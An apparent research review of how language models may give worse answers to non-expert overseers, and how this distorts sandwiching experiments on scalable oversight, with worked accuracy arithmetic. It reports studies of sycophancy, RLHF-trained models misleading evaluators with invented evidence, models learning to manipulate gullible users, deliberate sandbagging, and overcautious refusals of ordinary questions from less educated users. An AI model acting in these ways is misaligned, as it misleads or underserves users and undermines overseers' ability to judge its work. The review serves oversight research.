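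Probes trained on explicit cues scored 0.98 or 0.99 out of 1 on similar prompts, but only 0.39 to 0.43 at predicting the models' beliefs from real conversations. Probes trained on the real conversations scored 0.70 to 0.72 at the same task. Some of the drop may have occurred because the target changed from what the prompt stated to what the model answered when asked. Even so, findings from invented biographies may not hold for participants who never describe themselves.

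A probe that finds nothing is also hard to interpret. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) traced how a model infers facts about a user, such as guessing their gender from a liking for heavy weights. These inferences did not appear at a fixed position in the text, so a probe that reads only one position could miss them.

### When the representation changes the answer

Even if a probe can detect the user's apparent expertise in the model's activations, the model may not use that information in its answer. Researchers test this by steering the model, which means adding a chosen pattern of numbers to its activations while it writes, without changing the prompt. If the answer changes in the expected way, the added pattern can influence the answer.

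Chen and colleagues found that the best probe for reading a user's attribute was not the best for steering the model's replies. Their reading probes used activations from the end of an added remark about the attribute, while a second set used activations from the end of the user's own last message. The second set read education slightly less accurately (93% against 96%) but steered it better. With the second set, GPT-4 could tell which reply was for the more educated user on all 30 test questions, compared with 87% of them with the reading probes.

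In one example, steering changed a factual claim. When asked about travel to Hawaii, the chatbot initially suggested both direct and connecting flights. After the researchers steered it to treat the user as having low socioeconomic status, it answered that there were no direct flights.

Steering can also affect whether a model answers a user. Holmov and colleagues changed Llama-3.1-8B's representation of a user's intent from hostile to benign, and its refusals of harmful requests fell from 98% to 62%. Their steering was not very precise, however. In tests on the same model, it changed the targeted belief about the user 78% of the time and other beliefs 37% of the time. An effect that researchers attribute to perceived education could therefore come partly from another perceived trait.

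In *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, Fuentes and Mueller (2026) computed an "expertise direction" by averaging a model's activations on sentences such as "I've studied this topic in depth for years" and subtracting the average for sentences typical of a novice. They then scored users by how far the activations lay along this direction. Users who mentioned a profession relevant to their question generally scored higher than users who mentioned an unrelated one. Steering Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B toward expertise made their answers harder to read, and steering them the other way made the answers easier to read. They did not score the answers for correctness.

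In the same study, changing a user's stated race or gender often shifted the model's internal expertise score but barely changed the reading level of its answer.

In a hiring test, steering Llama-3-8B away from expertise cut the share of applicants it would hire from 95% to 41%. Without steering, though, the applicants it rejected often had higher expertise scores than those it accepted. Strong steering along the expertise direction could change the model's decisions, but the direction did not explain its ordinary choices. Similarly, this mechanism would confound an oversight experiment only if a participant's ordinary wording shifted the representation far enough to make the model's answer worse.

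Results from small models may not carry over to larger ones. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) examined a model's own preferences between tasks, not its view of users. On Qwen-3.5-122B, a probe predicted those preferences with a correlation of 0.95, but steering with it had about a fifteenth of the effect seen on the smaller Gemma-3-27B. This was a pilot with ten pairs of options, and other steering methods might have worked better.

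Outside researchers cannot access the activations of the most capable commercial models, so the evidence about those models comes from their behavior. *User Awareness in Frontier Models*, a 2026 study by Zhong and colleagues cited by Holmov and colleagues, found that such models change their behavior according to who they infer the user to be but rarely mention it. So if a model never comments on a participant's lack of expertise, that is weak evidence that it treated them like an expert.

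## Why would a model answer a weak judge differently?

Five explanations cover most of the behavior described so far: imitation of text in which naive questions get naive answers, simplification for a lay audience, sycophancy toward a mistaken belief, caution, and training on ratings from people who couldn't check the answers. More than one could apply to the same wrong answer. Sycophancy has the best evidence, but models seem to follow a user's mistaken belief at about the same rate whether the user claims to be a beginner or an expert. The evidence for the other four is mostly indirect.

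### Imitation

Language models are first trained to predict how a text continues. *AI Deception* (Park, Goldstein and colleagues, 2023) uses this to explain why models give worse answers to people who seem uneducated. In the training text, a question worded like a textbook tends to come with a textbook-quality answer, while a question full of typos may come with a poor one. A model that continues this pattern will give worse answers to people who write carelessly, without having that as a goal.

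Models learn false beliefs from what people write. *TruthfulQA* (2021), which introduced the misconception questions, reports that the best model it tested, a version of GPT-3, answered 58% of them truthfully, compared with 94% for people. Larger models were less truthful. They usually have more knowledge, so a lack of it is a poor explanation, and they may have been better at reproducing popular errors.

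Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023), in *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, suggest how a model could switch between accurate and inaccurate answers. They hypothesize that truthful sources share recognizable features, as do untruthful ones, and that a model infers which group it is imitating. As evidence, they used a model's activations before it answered to predict whether the answer would be truthful. Training a model on a set of facts also made it more truthful about topics outside that set.

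Their hypothesis is about who seems to be answering, though, and a lay participant only asks the question. Imitation would put that participant at a disadvantage only if a naive question made the model answer as a less reliable source would. That is plausible, since an amateur's question on a web forum often gets a reply from another amateur, but it needs evidence of its own.

If imitation is the cause, the errors should mostly be popular misconceptions, stated as plain fact. The tests with invented biographies partly fit this, because accuracy fell more consistently on misconception questions than on science exam questions. Claude's refusals fit badly, since people on forums seldom reply just to say they won't answer. Imitation also doesn't explain why several models from 2026 gave novices more facts than they gave experts.

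### Simplifying for a lay reader

A model may also give a layperson a worse answer when it tries to be clearer, for example by shortening "yes, below a certain dose" to "yes".

Models adjust their style to the reader. Steering a model's activations toward or away from apparent expertise changes how hard its answers are to read. Poole-Dayan and colleagues also found Claude imitating the speech of less educated users ("Well shucks, them's some mighty big scientific words"). Neither result shows that simpler or folksier answers leave out necessary conditions.

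A model that simplifies for a weak judge is likely to err by omission, such as by dropping an exception to keep its answer readable. It should be able to supply the exception when asked, but a participant who has never heard of it has little reason to ask. On multiple-choice questions, simplification should matter less when the participant pastes in the whole question, because the prompt then includes the facts that trigger the exception.

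### Agreeing with a mistaken belief

Sycophancy means fitting an answer to the user's stated or apparent beliefs at the expense of the truth. Non-experts are more exposed to it than experts because they hold more mistaken beliefs about the subject and often reveal those beliefs in how they phrase their questions.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *When Truth Is Overridden*, put multiple-choice questions from 57 academic subjects to seven models of about 7 billion parameters each. Before each question they added a wrong opinion, such as "I believe the right answer is B". The models chose the user's wrong answer 63.7% of the time on average, and individual models ranged from 46.6% to 95.1%. Random guessing would have matched it 25% of the time. (At least two of the models, OPT and Pythia, had no chat training, so some of the agreement may be simple repetition.)

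The researchers then had the user claim to be a beginner, an intermediate or an advanced student of the subject, up to "I am a professor in computer science". This hardly mattered, as each model's rate of agreement varied by no more than 4.4%.

Wang and colleagues also compared activations in two of the models and found that they largely overlapped across users' claimed levels of expertise. They conclude that the models do not encode claimed expertise. This conclusion is probably too strong, because Fuentes and Mueller found a usable expertise direction in a model closely related to one of these. The overlap may only mean that claimed expertise affects the activations much less than the rest of the prompt does.

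A larger study, *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein, October 2026), reached the same result about expertise. It tested 14 open-weight models on about 42,000 factual questions, with the user's opinion phrased in 21 ways. Every model was most accurate when the user suggested the right answer and least accurate when the user suggested a wrong one. But accuracy changed by at most two percentage points depending on whether the user claimed expertise in the area, in another area, or none.

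Other phrasings mattered much more. When the user presented a wrong opinion as shared with the model ("We think the answer is X. What do we think the answer is?"), average accuracy fell from 57% to 28%. Opinions that the user was "not very sure" about had the least influence, whether right or wrong. A lay participant's mistakes may therefore sway the model less if the participant admits to being unsure.

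Sycophancy therefore depends more on what participants say than on who they seem to be. A specialist and a novice who stated the same false belief would get much the same answer. Novices could still get worse answers on average because they state more false beliefs. A novice who states a correct hunch, however, could get a better answer than one who says nothing. Errors caused by sycophancy agree with what the participant already thought, so the participant is unlikely to question them.

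The cause of sycophancy is less clear than its effects. A common explanation is that raters prefer answers that agree with them. However, Perez and colleagues found in 2022 that larger models were more sycophantic and that further reinforcement learning did not increase sycophancy. *AI Deception* therefore suggests that sycophancy may be a sophisticated kind of imitation. Seo and colleagues found that larger models gave in to wrong opinions less often, but their questions had a single verifiable answer, whereas the 2022 tests included political questions.

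### Caution

Developers train models to withhold some information from people who might use it to cause harm. A model may extend that caution to people who might misunderstand an answer, and so refuse to tell a layperson something it would tell a specialist.

The clearest examples come from Claude's replies to the invented villagers. One refusal ended, "I would not want to guess and possibly mislead you". Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that training on human feedback may discourage a model from answering when it risks misinforming someone. This is a conjecture, because they compared finished models and so can't tell which stage of training produced the refusals.

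The subjects Claude refused to discuss with less educated users from Iran or Russia included women's health, Judaism and the September 11 attacks. These subjects also don't fit a simple rule about danger. Some of the refusals seem to reflect a stereotype about which subjects are sensitive for an Iranian or a Russian more than a judgement about what the person could do with the answer.

Caution mostly produces refusals, vague replies and advice to consult a professional. A participant who gets one of these may do better by asking again without the personal details that prompted it.

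### Ratings from people who couldn't check

Training on human ratings rewards whatever looks right to the raters. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether this training, known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), makes errors harder to catch. They trained one 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs, both with rewards from an automatic stand-in for human ratings. People then judged outputs from before and after the training.

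The reading questions came from the QuALITY dataset, whose passages average about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), and evaluators had three minutes for each answer. The programming problems came from the APPS dataset. Evaluators had ten minutes per program and could run it on their own tests.

Training barely improved correctness, but evaluators approved more of the outputs. Their false positive rate, the share of wrong outputs they accepted, rose from 41.0% to 65.1% on QuALITY and from 29.6% to 47.9% on APPS. The trained model argued for wrong answers more consistently, invented more convincing evidence, and wrote programs that were harder to read. In one example, a faulty program passed every test the evaluators had written but only 26.8% of the dataset's full set of tests.

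In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll attribute much of this result to major bugs. In the reading task, the code cut each passage to 482 tokens before giving it to the model, so the model usually couldn't have found the answer. The reward model, which scored answers during training, was not given the passage at all, so it could only reward arguments that sounded good.

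They corrected one of the three experiments, the reading task that used a general-purpose reward model. They restored the full passages, switched to a newer model that could read them, and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original experiment it stayed near 50%. They did not repeat the human evaluations, so they have not shown that the corrected model misleads people less.

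The missing passages may not be the whole explanation. When the critics withheld the text again but kept the newer model and the reasoning step, accuracy was considerably lower, but it no longer fell as the reward rose. The programming result may hold up better. The code cut off about 30% of the problem descriptions, but the critics would be somewhat surprised if such flaws explained most of the effect there. The original team replied that cutting long inputs is common in practice, and that it had withheld the passage to simulate raters without enough time to read it.

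The critics accept that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead, but they doubt that this experiment shows how strong the effect of that incentive is in ordinary training. Until someone repeats the human evaluations with a corrected model, the increases of 24.1 and 18.3 points are a poor guide to the size of that effect.

#### Convincing everyone is different from singling out weak raters

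Even if the increases are accurate, they show only that the trained model became more convincing to evaluators in general, not that it treated weak raters differently. The model had no information about who would judge each answer, and the researchers did not compare evaluators of different ability.

Training of this kind favors whichever answer has the highest expected approval, given everything the model can see. Suppose that experts approve a true answer 90% of the time and a popular misconception 20% of the time, while lay raters approve the true answer 40% of the time and the misconception 60%. What the model learns depends on who the raters are and whether it can tell them apart:

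- If half the raters are experts and the model can't tell who is rating, the true answer gets 65% approval and the misconception 40%. Everyone gets the true answer.
- If only a fifth are experts and the model still can't tell, the true answer gets 50% and the misconception 52%. Everyone gets the misconception, including experts.
- If the model can tell, experts get the true answer and lay people get the misconception, whatever the mix.

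Only the last case is the suspected confound. In the middle case, the model gives worse answers to everyone, including a specialist who asks the same question.

Poole-Dayan and colleagues propose something close to the last case. Raters with little expertise probably prefer answers that confirm what they already believe, so training may teach a model to give less accurate answers to people who seem less educated. This can happen only if the training prompts contain some sign of the rater's education.

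Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) showed in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* that a model can learn to single out gullible users when there are signs that identify them. They trained Llama-3-8B on feedback from simulated users, some of whom asked a therapy chatbot about urges such as drug use. A gullible minority gave good ratings when the chatbot encouraged these urges, while the independent majority rewarded sound advice.

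Even when only 2% of users were gullible, the model learned to encourage harmful behavior in those users while advising the others appropriately. It did so even when those users were not described as gullible. In the 2% condition, its scores on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity were no different from before training, because those tests didn't include the cues it had learned to respond to.

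These were simulated users with deliberately exploitable feedback, and the harm was bad advice rather than factual error. Williams and colleagues also point out that paid raters are harder to target individually, because a model usually has no information about the person who will judge its answer and can only learn what works on raters on average. Raters who hold the conversation themselves, as Anthropic's did in a 2022 project, are an exception because their messages reveal something about them. The same risk applies to ratings from ordinary users.

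If a model answers weak judges differently because it was trained on weak raters' ratings, the overseer should see wrong answers that are well argued and supported by invented or selective evidence. If the model could also identify weak raters during training, specialists should see fewer of these answers than lay people do.

### Could a model underperform deliberately?

None of these explanations requires a model to hold back on purpose. Researchers also study sandbagging, which here means that a model deliberately does worse than it could because doing badly serves some goal. A supervisor who can't check the work would have trouble noticing this.

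Much of what researchers know about deliberate underperformance comes from models they trained or instructed to underperform. In *Removing Sandbagging in LLMs by Training with Weak Supervision*, researchers trained a capable model to underperform in mathematics, science and programming, then tried to recover its real ability using only weaker models as supervisors. Training it on a weak supervisor's examples and then with reinforcement learning reliably recovered that ability, but could fail if the model could tell training from normal use, because it could then do well in training and underperform afterwards. Because the researchers trained the model to underperform, the experiment is not evidence that ordinary models underperform for lay users.

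Imitation and deliberate underperformance can both produce a wrong answer from a model that knows the right one, so the error alone may not distinguish them. The model's written reasoning sometimes can, because it may include a motive for underperforming that a model merely continuing a pattern in text would not have. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), a critical review of research on AI scheming, describes a model that was told in its instructions that it would not be deployed if more than half its answers were correct. It scored lower than it did without that instruction and wrote in its reasoning that it needed to underperform.

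Researchers could also vary the consequences of a good answer while leaving the user's message unchanged. Imitation depends on wording, so an imitating model's answers should improve when someone corrects the message's spelling and vocabulary, and stay the same when only the consequences change. If the model is deliberately underperforming, its answers should change with the consequences but not with the wording. A multiple-choice score well below chance would be another sign of deliberate underperformance, because a model has to recognize right answers to avoid them that consistently. However, questions built around popular misconceptions can also push an imitating model below chance.

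A model may be deliberately answering a weak judge differently even if its written reasoning doesn't say so. When Williams and colleagues trained models to exploit gullible users, the models' written reasoning almost always justified the harmful advice as being for the user's own good.

The table below covers the five main explanations. Deliberate underperformance is not in it because it doesn't predict any particular kind of error.

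| Explanation | What changes the answer | What an overseer would see |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation | Naive or careless wording | Popular misconceptions stated as fact |
| Simplification | Signs of a lay reader | True statements with a condition or exception missing |
| Sycophancy | A mistaken belief in the message | Wrong answers that agree with the overseer |
| Caution | Signs that the user might misuse or misunderstand the answer | Refusals, vague replies and referrals to a professional |
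| Ratings from people who couldn't check | Signs of a weak rater, if the model could see them in training; otherwise everyone gets the same answer | Well-argued wrong answers with invented or selective evidence |

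## How could this inflate or hide a measured gain from oversight?

If a model gives non-experts worse answers, their score usually falls and the oversight method looks worse than it is. But the same behavior can make a method look better than it is, or change which of two methods scores higher. Arithmetic for two-choice questions shows when each happens. The numbers are invented unless they come from a named study.

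### Team accuracy on a two-choice question

Suppose the overseer reads one answer from the model and either accepts it or rejects it in favor of the other option. Three quantities then determine how often the team is right:

- accuracy received (q), the share of right answers among those the model gives participants;
- acceptance rate (a), the probability that the overseer accepts a right answer;
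- detection rate (r), the probability that the overseer rejects a wrong answer.

The team is right if the model gives a right answer and the overseer accepts it, which has probability q·a. It is also right if the model gives a wrong answer and the overseer rejects it, because only the right option is left. That has probability (1 − q)·r. Adding the two gives:

team accuracy = q·a + (1 − q)·r

Suppose overseers accept 90% of right answers (a = 0.9) and catch 40% of wrong ones (r = 0.4). If the model answers 80% of questions correctly (q = 0.80), the team's accuracy is 0.72 + 0.08 = 0.80, the same as the model's alone. Out of 100 questions, the overseers reject 8 right answers and catch 8 wrong ones.

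Real people can have rates like these. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) gives counts from seven studies in which clinicians made a diagnosis, saw an AI system's diagnosis, and then made a final decision. In a study of small-bowel lesions, the counts work out to q = 0.81, a = 0.90 and r = 0.39, with a team accuracy of 0.80. The participants were medical professionals judging simulated AI advice, so lay people talking to a chatbot may have quite different rates.

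### How worse answers hide a gain

Now suppose the model is less accurate when non-experts ask, so q falls to 0.70, while a and r stay the same. Team accuracy falls to 0.63 + 0.12 = 0.75. Compared with the model-alone baseline of 0.80, the participants seem to have lowered accuracy by 5 points, although they raised it by 5 points from the 0.70 of the answers they received.

They did this with no more skill than before. At q = 0.80 they gained nothing on the answers they received, and at q = 0.70 they gained 5 points only because they had more errors to catch and fewer right answers to throw away. Comparing the team with the answers it received therefore corrects the false impression of harm, but it doesn't measure skill, which requires a and r.

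Overseers improve on the answers they receive when the wrong answers they catch outnumber the right answers they reject, or (1 − q)·r > q·(1 − a), where q is the share of answers that are right, r is the share of wrong answers they catch, and a is the share of right answers they accept. Campagner and colleagues derive essentially the same condition for teams in which the AI is the more accurate member and the team always keeps an answer both members agree on. In four of their seven studies, the clinicians' harmful overrides outnumbered their corrections, and the team scored below the AI.

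A gain is hidden whenever the team's accuracy is above that of the answers participants received but below the model-alone baseline. In the invented example, participants would have to catch 57% of wrong answers, instead of 40%, to match the baseline.

Misreading the score could also lead researchers to choose the wrong remedy. According to *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024), when a team beats people alone but not the AI alone, this suggests that people rely on the AI too little. Researchers who drew that conclusion here might tell participants to trust the model more. If participants then accepted every answer, their accuracy would fall from 0.75 to 0.70.

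### Why deference makes the effect larger

The formula equals r + q·(a − r), so a change in q changes team accuracy by that amount times (a − r). In the example, that is 0.10 × 0.5, or 5 percentage points.

The difference a − r measures how much the team's answer depends on the model's. Overseers who accept every model answer have a = 1 and r = 0, so their accuracy equals q and they lose the full 10 points. Overseers who ignore the model and are right 70% of the time on their own have a = r = 0.7, so they lose nothing.

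The overall rate of reliance isn't enough to work this out. Researchers need to know how often people follow the AI when it is right and how often they follow it when it is wrong. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives the example of an AI that is right two-thirds of the time and people who follow it two-thirds of the time. The team is always right if people override the AI only when it is wrong, but is right just a third of the time if they override it only when it is right.

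The clinical studies show how much a − r can vary. In a study of knee scans, the AI was about as accurate as in the small-bowel study (0.80), but the counts give a = 0.80 and r = 0.66. If q fell by 10 points and these rates stayed the same, the radiologists reading knee scans would lose 1.4 points and the clinicians judging small-bowel lesions would lose 5.1.

People who commit to their own answer before seeing the AI's may be fairly well protected against wrong AI answers. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) analyzed more than 41,000 decisions from ten datasets, on tasks like diagnosing skin cancer and spotting faked videos. When people's own judgment differed from the AI's, they switched to a right AI answer only 34% of the time and rejected a wrong one 80% of the time.

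Berger and colleagues also give a formula for the accuracy of such teams, which assumes that people and the AI err independently and that people never abandon an answer the AI agrees with. On those assumptions, someone who would be right half the time alone would have a = 0.67 and r = 0.40, so a 10-point fall in q would lower the team's accuracy by 2.7 points. Participants in sandwiching experiments may well defer more than this, since researchers choose tasks that the participants can't do reliably.

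### How a protocol can seem to improve judgment

Suppose researchers compare ordinary chat with a protocol that has participants look up the technical terms in each question and make precise requests to the model. The protocol doesn't improve their judgment, so a = 0.9 and r = 0.4 in both groups. But the participants who follow it write like experts, and the model answers 80% of their questions correctly instead of 70%. They score 0.80, against 0.75 for the ordinary chat group, and researchers could easily credit the 5-point gain to better judgment of the model's answers.

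The extra right answers are real. Bowman and colleagues thought their participants' prompting had led the model to argue for the right answer more often than it had chosen that answer in the baseline tests. But a protocol that works only by disguising the user would not improve the answers of a model that already answered everyone equally well, or help participants catch the errors that the model makes with experts.

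A change in the model's answers can also look like error detection. In one experiment reported in *Confirmation bias*, 192 participants each discussed four two-choice questions with a model. The researchers chose each set of four to include exactly one question that the model got wrong when asked directly. Participants answered 72 of these 192 questions correctly. Counting all 72 as detected errors gives a rate of 38%, but in 20 of those conversations the model had supported the right answer, so the participant had no error to catch. Without those 20, the rate is 52 out of 172, or 30%, assuming that the model gave the wrong answer in all the other conversations.

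*Confirmation bias* attributes the changed answers to differences in how participants prompted the model, chance, or both. Nothing suggests that perceived expertise played a part. Whatever the cause, researchers who score detection against the model-alone baseline will get the wrong rate.

A team's accuracy can also rise without a change in q or much improvement at catching errors. In Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, participants saw a model's two most likely answers, with explanations, to questions it was unsure about. Their accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the model's own 37.7%. They improved by 17.4 points on questions the model got right and by 5.3 points on those it got wrong, and the second gain was not statistically significant. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) argues more generally that team accuracy can't show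 whether people adopted right advice more often or got better at telling right advice from wrong. When people converse with a chatbot, researchers also have to consider whether the advice itself changed.

#### Errors that are easier to catch

A model might give non-experts answers that are wrong more often but also more obviously wrong, for instance because they contradict themselves. Suppose q is again 0.70, but participants now catch 60% of the errors. Team accuracy is then 0.63 + 0.18 = 0.81, a point above the model-alone baseline.

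The errors this model makes when it answers as it would for an expert matter more for a method meant to supervise a model at its best. Non-experts would catch only 40% of those errors, but researchers might conclude that non-experts can catch most of the model's errors.

This requires a large change in r, which must rise above 0.57 to make up for the fall in q. If only the additional errors are crude, the catch rate on those errors must rise even more. For example, if the model gets 20 of 100 questions wrong for everyone and another 10 wrong only for non-experts, participants who still catch 40% of the 20 must catch all of the other 10 to reach 60% overall. The scenario is more plausible if the model writes all its answers to non-experts less persuasively. There seems to be no direct test of whether people catch errors written for novices more easily than errors written for experts.

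### Why random assignment to protocols is not enough

Random assignment makes it unlikely that the more skilled participants all use the same protocol, but it doesn't keep q equal between groups if one protocol changes how participants write. The change in q is then an effect of the protocol. Even if both groups receive equally poor answers, the measured gain can be too large or too small.

If a protocol raises the detection rate r from 0.4 to 0.6, team accuracy rises by (1 − q) × 0.2, because better detection helps only when the model is wrong. That gain is 4 points when the model's accuracy q is 0.80 and 6 points when q is 0.70. The participants' skill improves by the same amount in both cases, but the measured gain is 50% larger when the model gives them worse answers.

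For a protocol that helps participants recognize right answers, the bias runs the other way. Raising a from 0.90 to 0.96 adds q × 0.06, which is 4.8 points at q = 0.80 and 4.2 points at q = 0.70. Worse answers can therefore change which protocol wins:

| Invented example | a | r | Team accuracy if q = 0.80 | Team accuracy if q = 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.800 | 0.750 |
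| Protocol that improves detection | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.840 | 0.810 |
| Protocol that improves acceptance | 0.96 | 0.40 | 0.848 | 0.792 |

If the model gave non-experts its usual answers, the acceptance protocol would be slightly ahead. When the model gives them worse answers, the detection protocol is ahead by nearly 2 points. A well-randomized experiment would correctly show which protocol is better for this model, but the ranking might not hold for a model that treats non-experts differently.

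A protocol can also hide its own benefit. Suppose participants have to restate each question in their own words, which helps them think and raises r from 0.4 to 0.6. If their wording also makes them look like novices and q falls from 0.80 to 0.70, team accuracy rises from 0.80 to 0.81, a measured gain of 1 point. The improvement in detection alone would have raised it by 4 points.

### Comparing non-experts with experts

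Some researchers compare what non-experts and experts achieve with the same model. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026), which covers non-experts directing a model to write software, describes using the gap between the two to measure the effect of an oversight method.

Suppose the experts accept 95% of right answers and catch 80% of wrong ones. If 80% of the model's answers are right, the experts score 92%. Suppose non-experts would score 80% on equally good answers, a gap of 12 points. If the model gives them answers that are only 70% right, they score 75% and the gap grows to 17 points. Researchers would probably attribute the whole gap to the non-experts' lack of skill, although 5 points come from the worse answers. A protocol that only made non-experts write like experts could then close those 5 points and appear to have improved their skill.

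Worse answers to experts would distort the comparison less, because experts depend less on the model. If q fell to 0.70 for the experts only, their score would drop from 0.92 to 0.905, and the gap would shrink from 12 points to 10.5. Most of the models in the 2026 smoking audit did give self-described experts fewer facts than novices, though an answer with fewer facts isn't necessarily wrong.

This problem doesn't arise when an AI gives everyone the same prediction for each case. In studies of that kind, Berger and colleagues found no systematic difference in how strong and weak performers used the advice. Strong performers scored higher than weak ones both with and without the AI's help.

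### Effects on participants' confidence

Participants in a sandwiching experiment are supposed to end up with both right answers and justified confidence in them. Worse answers from the model make this harder, because they change how much participants should trust their own decisions.

In the original example, with q = 0.80, participants accept 84 answers out of 100, and 72 of those (86%) are right. With q = 0.70, they accept 81, and 63 of those (78%) are right, but the share of rejected answers that are wrong rises from 50% to 63%. Participants whose confidence was calibrated to the better answers would therefore be about 8 points overconfident when they accept an answer and 13 points underconfident when they reject one. Researchers could mistake this for poor judgment, although the participants' only mistake was to expect the answers an expert would get.

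The researchers could cause the mistake themselves. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* separates people's beliefs about how often an AI is right from their decisions about particular answers. It suggests that researchers could tell people with inaccurate beliefs how accurate the AI was on examples kept back for testing. But if researchers measured that accuracy with exam-style prompts and told participants that the model was right 80% of the time, they would mislead participants if only 70% of the answers they received were right.

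Participants are unlikely to correct this on their own. In a second experiment from *Confirmation bias*, 106 freelancers saw a model's answer to each question and then spent about 20 minutes researching it online. The research made them more confident in the model's answers, including the wrong ones. If participants in other experiments behave similarly, a model that gives more wrong answers will leave them confidently wrong more often. In Bowman and colleagues' experiment, access to the model raised participants' average confidence on exam questions from 54% to 80%, while their accuracy rose from 57% to 75%, so they went from slightly underconfident to slightly overconfident.

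How the model falls short may also matter. A sycophantic error should raise the participant's confidence, while hedges and advice to see a professional may lower it even when the model's answer is right.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula assumes that the participant judges a single answer, that there are only two options, and that a and r don't change with q. The last assumption is probably the weakest, because a model that answers non-experts less accurately may also make different kinds of errors and explain its answers differently.

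The loss in team accuracy depends on how participants handle the questions where the model's answer got worse. If 10 right answers out of 100 become wrong and participants catch 40% of those, team accuracy falls from 0.80 to 0.75. If the new errors match the participants' own misconceptions, they might catch only 10%, and accuracy would fall to 0.72. If the model instead refuses to answer those 10 questions and participants guess, they will get half of them right and score 0.76.

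*When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (2026) shows mathematically that a team can beat both of its members only if their errors are not too strongly correlated. Sycophancy strengthens that correlation, because it makes the model wrong where the participant is wrong.

The way a model presents an answer can change a and r even if the answer stays the same. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested language models as overseers by varying the record of steps shown with a recommendation, and reports that these records changed how readily the overseers rejected it. People may react similarly. Suppose the model gives non-experts right answers as often as it gives them to experts (q = 0.80), but explains them so vaguely to non-experts that a drops from 0.9 to 0.8. Team accuracy falls from 0.80 to 0.72. Researchers who only marked the model's answers right or wrong would not detect that it treated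 non-experts differently.

#### More than two options

With four options, a participant who rejects a wrong answer still has to choose among the other three. If they then choose correctly with probability s, team accuracy becomes q·a + (1 − q)·r·s. A participant who guesses has s = 1/3.

In the invented example, this lowers team accuracy to 0.75 at q = 0.80 and 0.67 at q = 0.70. The same fall in q now lowers accuracy by nearly 8 points instead of 5, because participants correct fewer of the wrong answers they catch. In both cases, they would have been more accurate if they had accepted every answer they received. Participants with some knowledge of the subject would choose better than chance and lose less accuracy.

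#### More than one turn

In a longer conversation, q is no longer a single number, because the model may change its answer when the participant challenges it or starts again and asks differently. Bowman and colleagues' participants found that the model reliably accepted corrections but sometimes deferred to their misunderstandings. The model's final answer therefore depends partly on how well the participant questions it. If researchers calculate q from the model's first answers, they leave out what it gets right only after good questioning, but if they use its final answers, q includes some of the participants' skill.

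Asking the same question several times helps only if the errors vary. Suppose a participant asks a two-choice question three times in separate conversations and takes the majority answer. If the model is right 70% of the time and its errors are independent, the majority will be right 78% of the time. But if the model gives a novice the same answer every time, whether right or wrong, the majority will still be right only 70% of the time, and the participant may take the repetition as a sign that the answer is reliable.

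## Could it have affected the first sandwiching experiment?

In 2022 Bowman and colleagues found that people working with a language model answered more questions correctly than either did alone. Worse answers to non-experts are unlikely to have produced that result, because they would normally have lowered the assisted score, but they could have made the gain look smaller than it was. Nobody seems to have published how many of the model's answers to participants were right, so the size of any such effect is unknown.

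A later reanalysis of the transcripts raises a different doubt, that participants may have beaten the model simply by answering the questions they knew and accepting its answers to the rest. For the exam questions, this explanation has more support than the confound, and it doesn't require the model to have treated anyone differently.

### The experiment

Bowman and colleagues hired ten contractors, five for each of two tasks. One task used MMLU, a collection of four-choice exam questions on subjects such as law and sociology. The other used four-choice reading questions from QuALITY, with a limit of five minutes per question.

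Without help, one person in each group scored far higher than the other four, with 84% against their average of 57% on MMLU and 89% against 49% on QuALITY. The researchers dropped both high scorers because someone who outperforms the model is not a weak overseer. They acknowledge that dropping them made it harder to observe cases where the model failed to help.

The remaining participants each answered 100 questions with the model's help and then a different 100 without it. The model was a chat assistant with 52 billion parameters. Participants questioned it in their own words and could reset the conversation, which removed the earlier messages from the model's context. The chat already contained the text for QuALITY questions.

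Participants saw the correct answer after each question. This broke the usual rule against expert help, but it let them find out which ways of questioning the model worked. It should also have taught them how far to trust the answers the model gave them. Their accuracy rose by only 0.7 points on average between the first and second halves of the assisted questions, so they probably learned little that raised their scores.

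The percentages of correct answers were as follows:

| Condition | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| Participants alone | 57.2 | 48.6 |
| Model alone, bare exam prompt | 57.2 | 59.2 |
| Model alone, best method | 65.6 | 66.9 |
| Participants with the model | 75.4 | 76.8 |
| Four assisted participants, voting | 78.0 | 86.0 |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0 | 93.5 |

For the best model-alone method, the researchers had the model reason step by step 20 times and kept the reasoning that a second model, trained on human preferences, rated highest. On MMLU they also showed the first model five solved examples.

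### Which comparisons could be wrong, and in which direction

If the model gave participants worse answers than it would have given experts, the three main comparisons would shift like this:

| Comparison | MMLU | QuALITY | Likely effect of worse answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assisted participants against unaided ones | +18.2 | +28.2 | Gain looks too small |
| Assisted participants against the best model-alone method | +9.8 | +9.9 | Gain looks too small |
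| Assisted participants against experts | −14.6 | −16.7 | Shortfall looks too large |

The first two comparisons are the positive findings, so correcting for the confound would usually strengthen them. But the confound could lead someone to conclude from the shortfall in the third that lay people can't judge a model's claims well enough, when part of the problem was the quality of the claims.

The gains could still be overstated in two ways. The model's errors for non-experts might have been unusually easy to catch, though detection would have to rise a lot to make up for the drop in quality. Or participants might have received better answers than the exam prompt produced, in which case some of their advantage over the model alone would come from how they asked rather than how they judged the replies.

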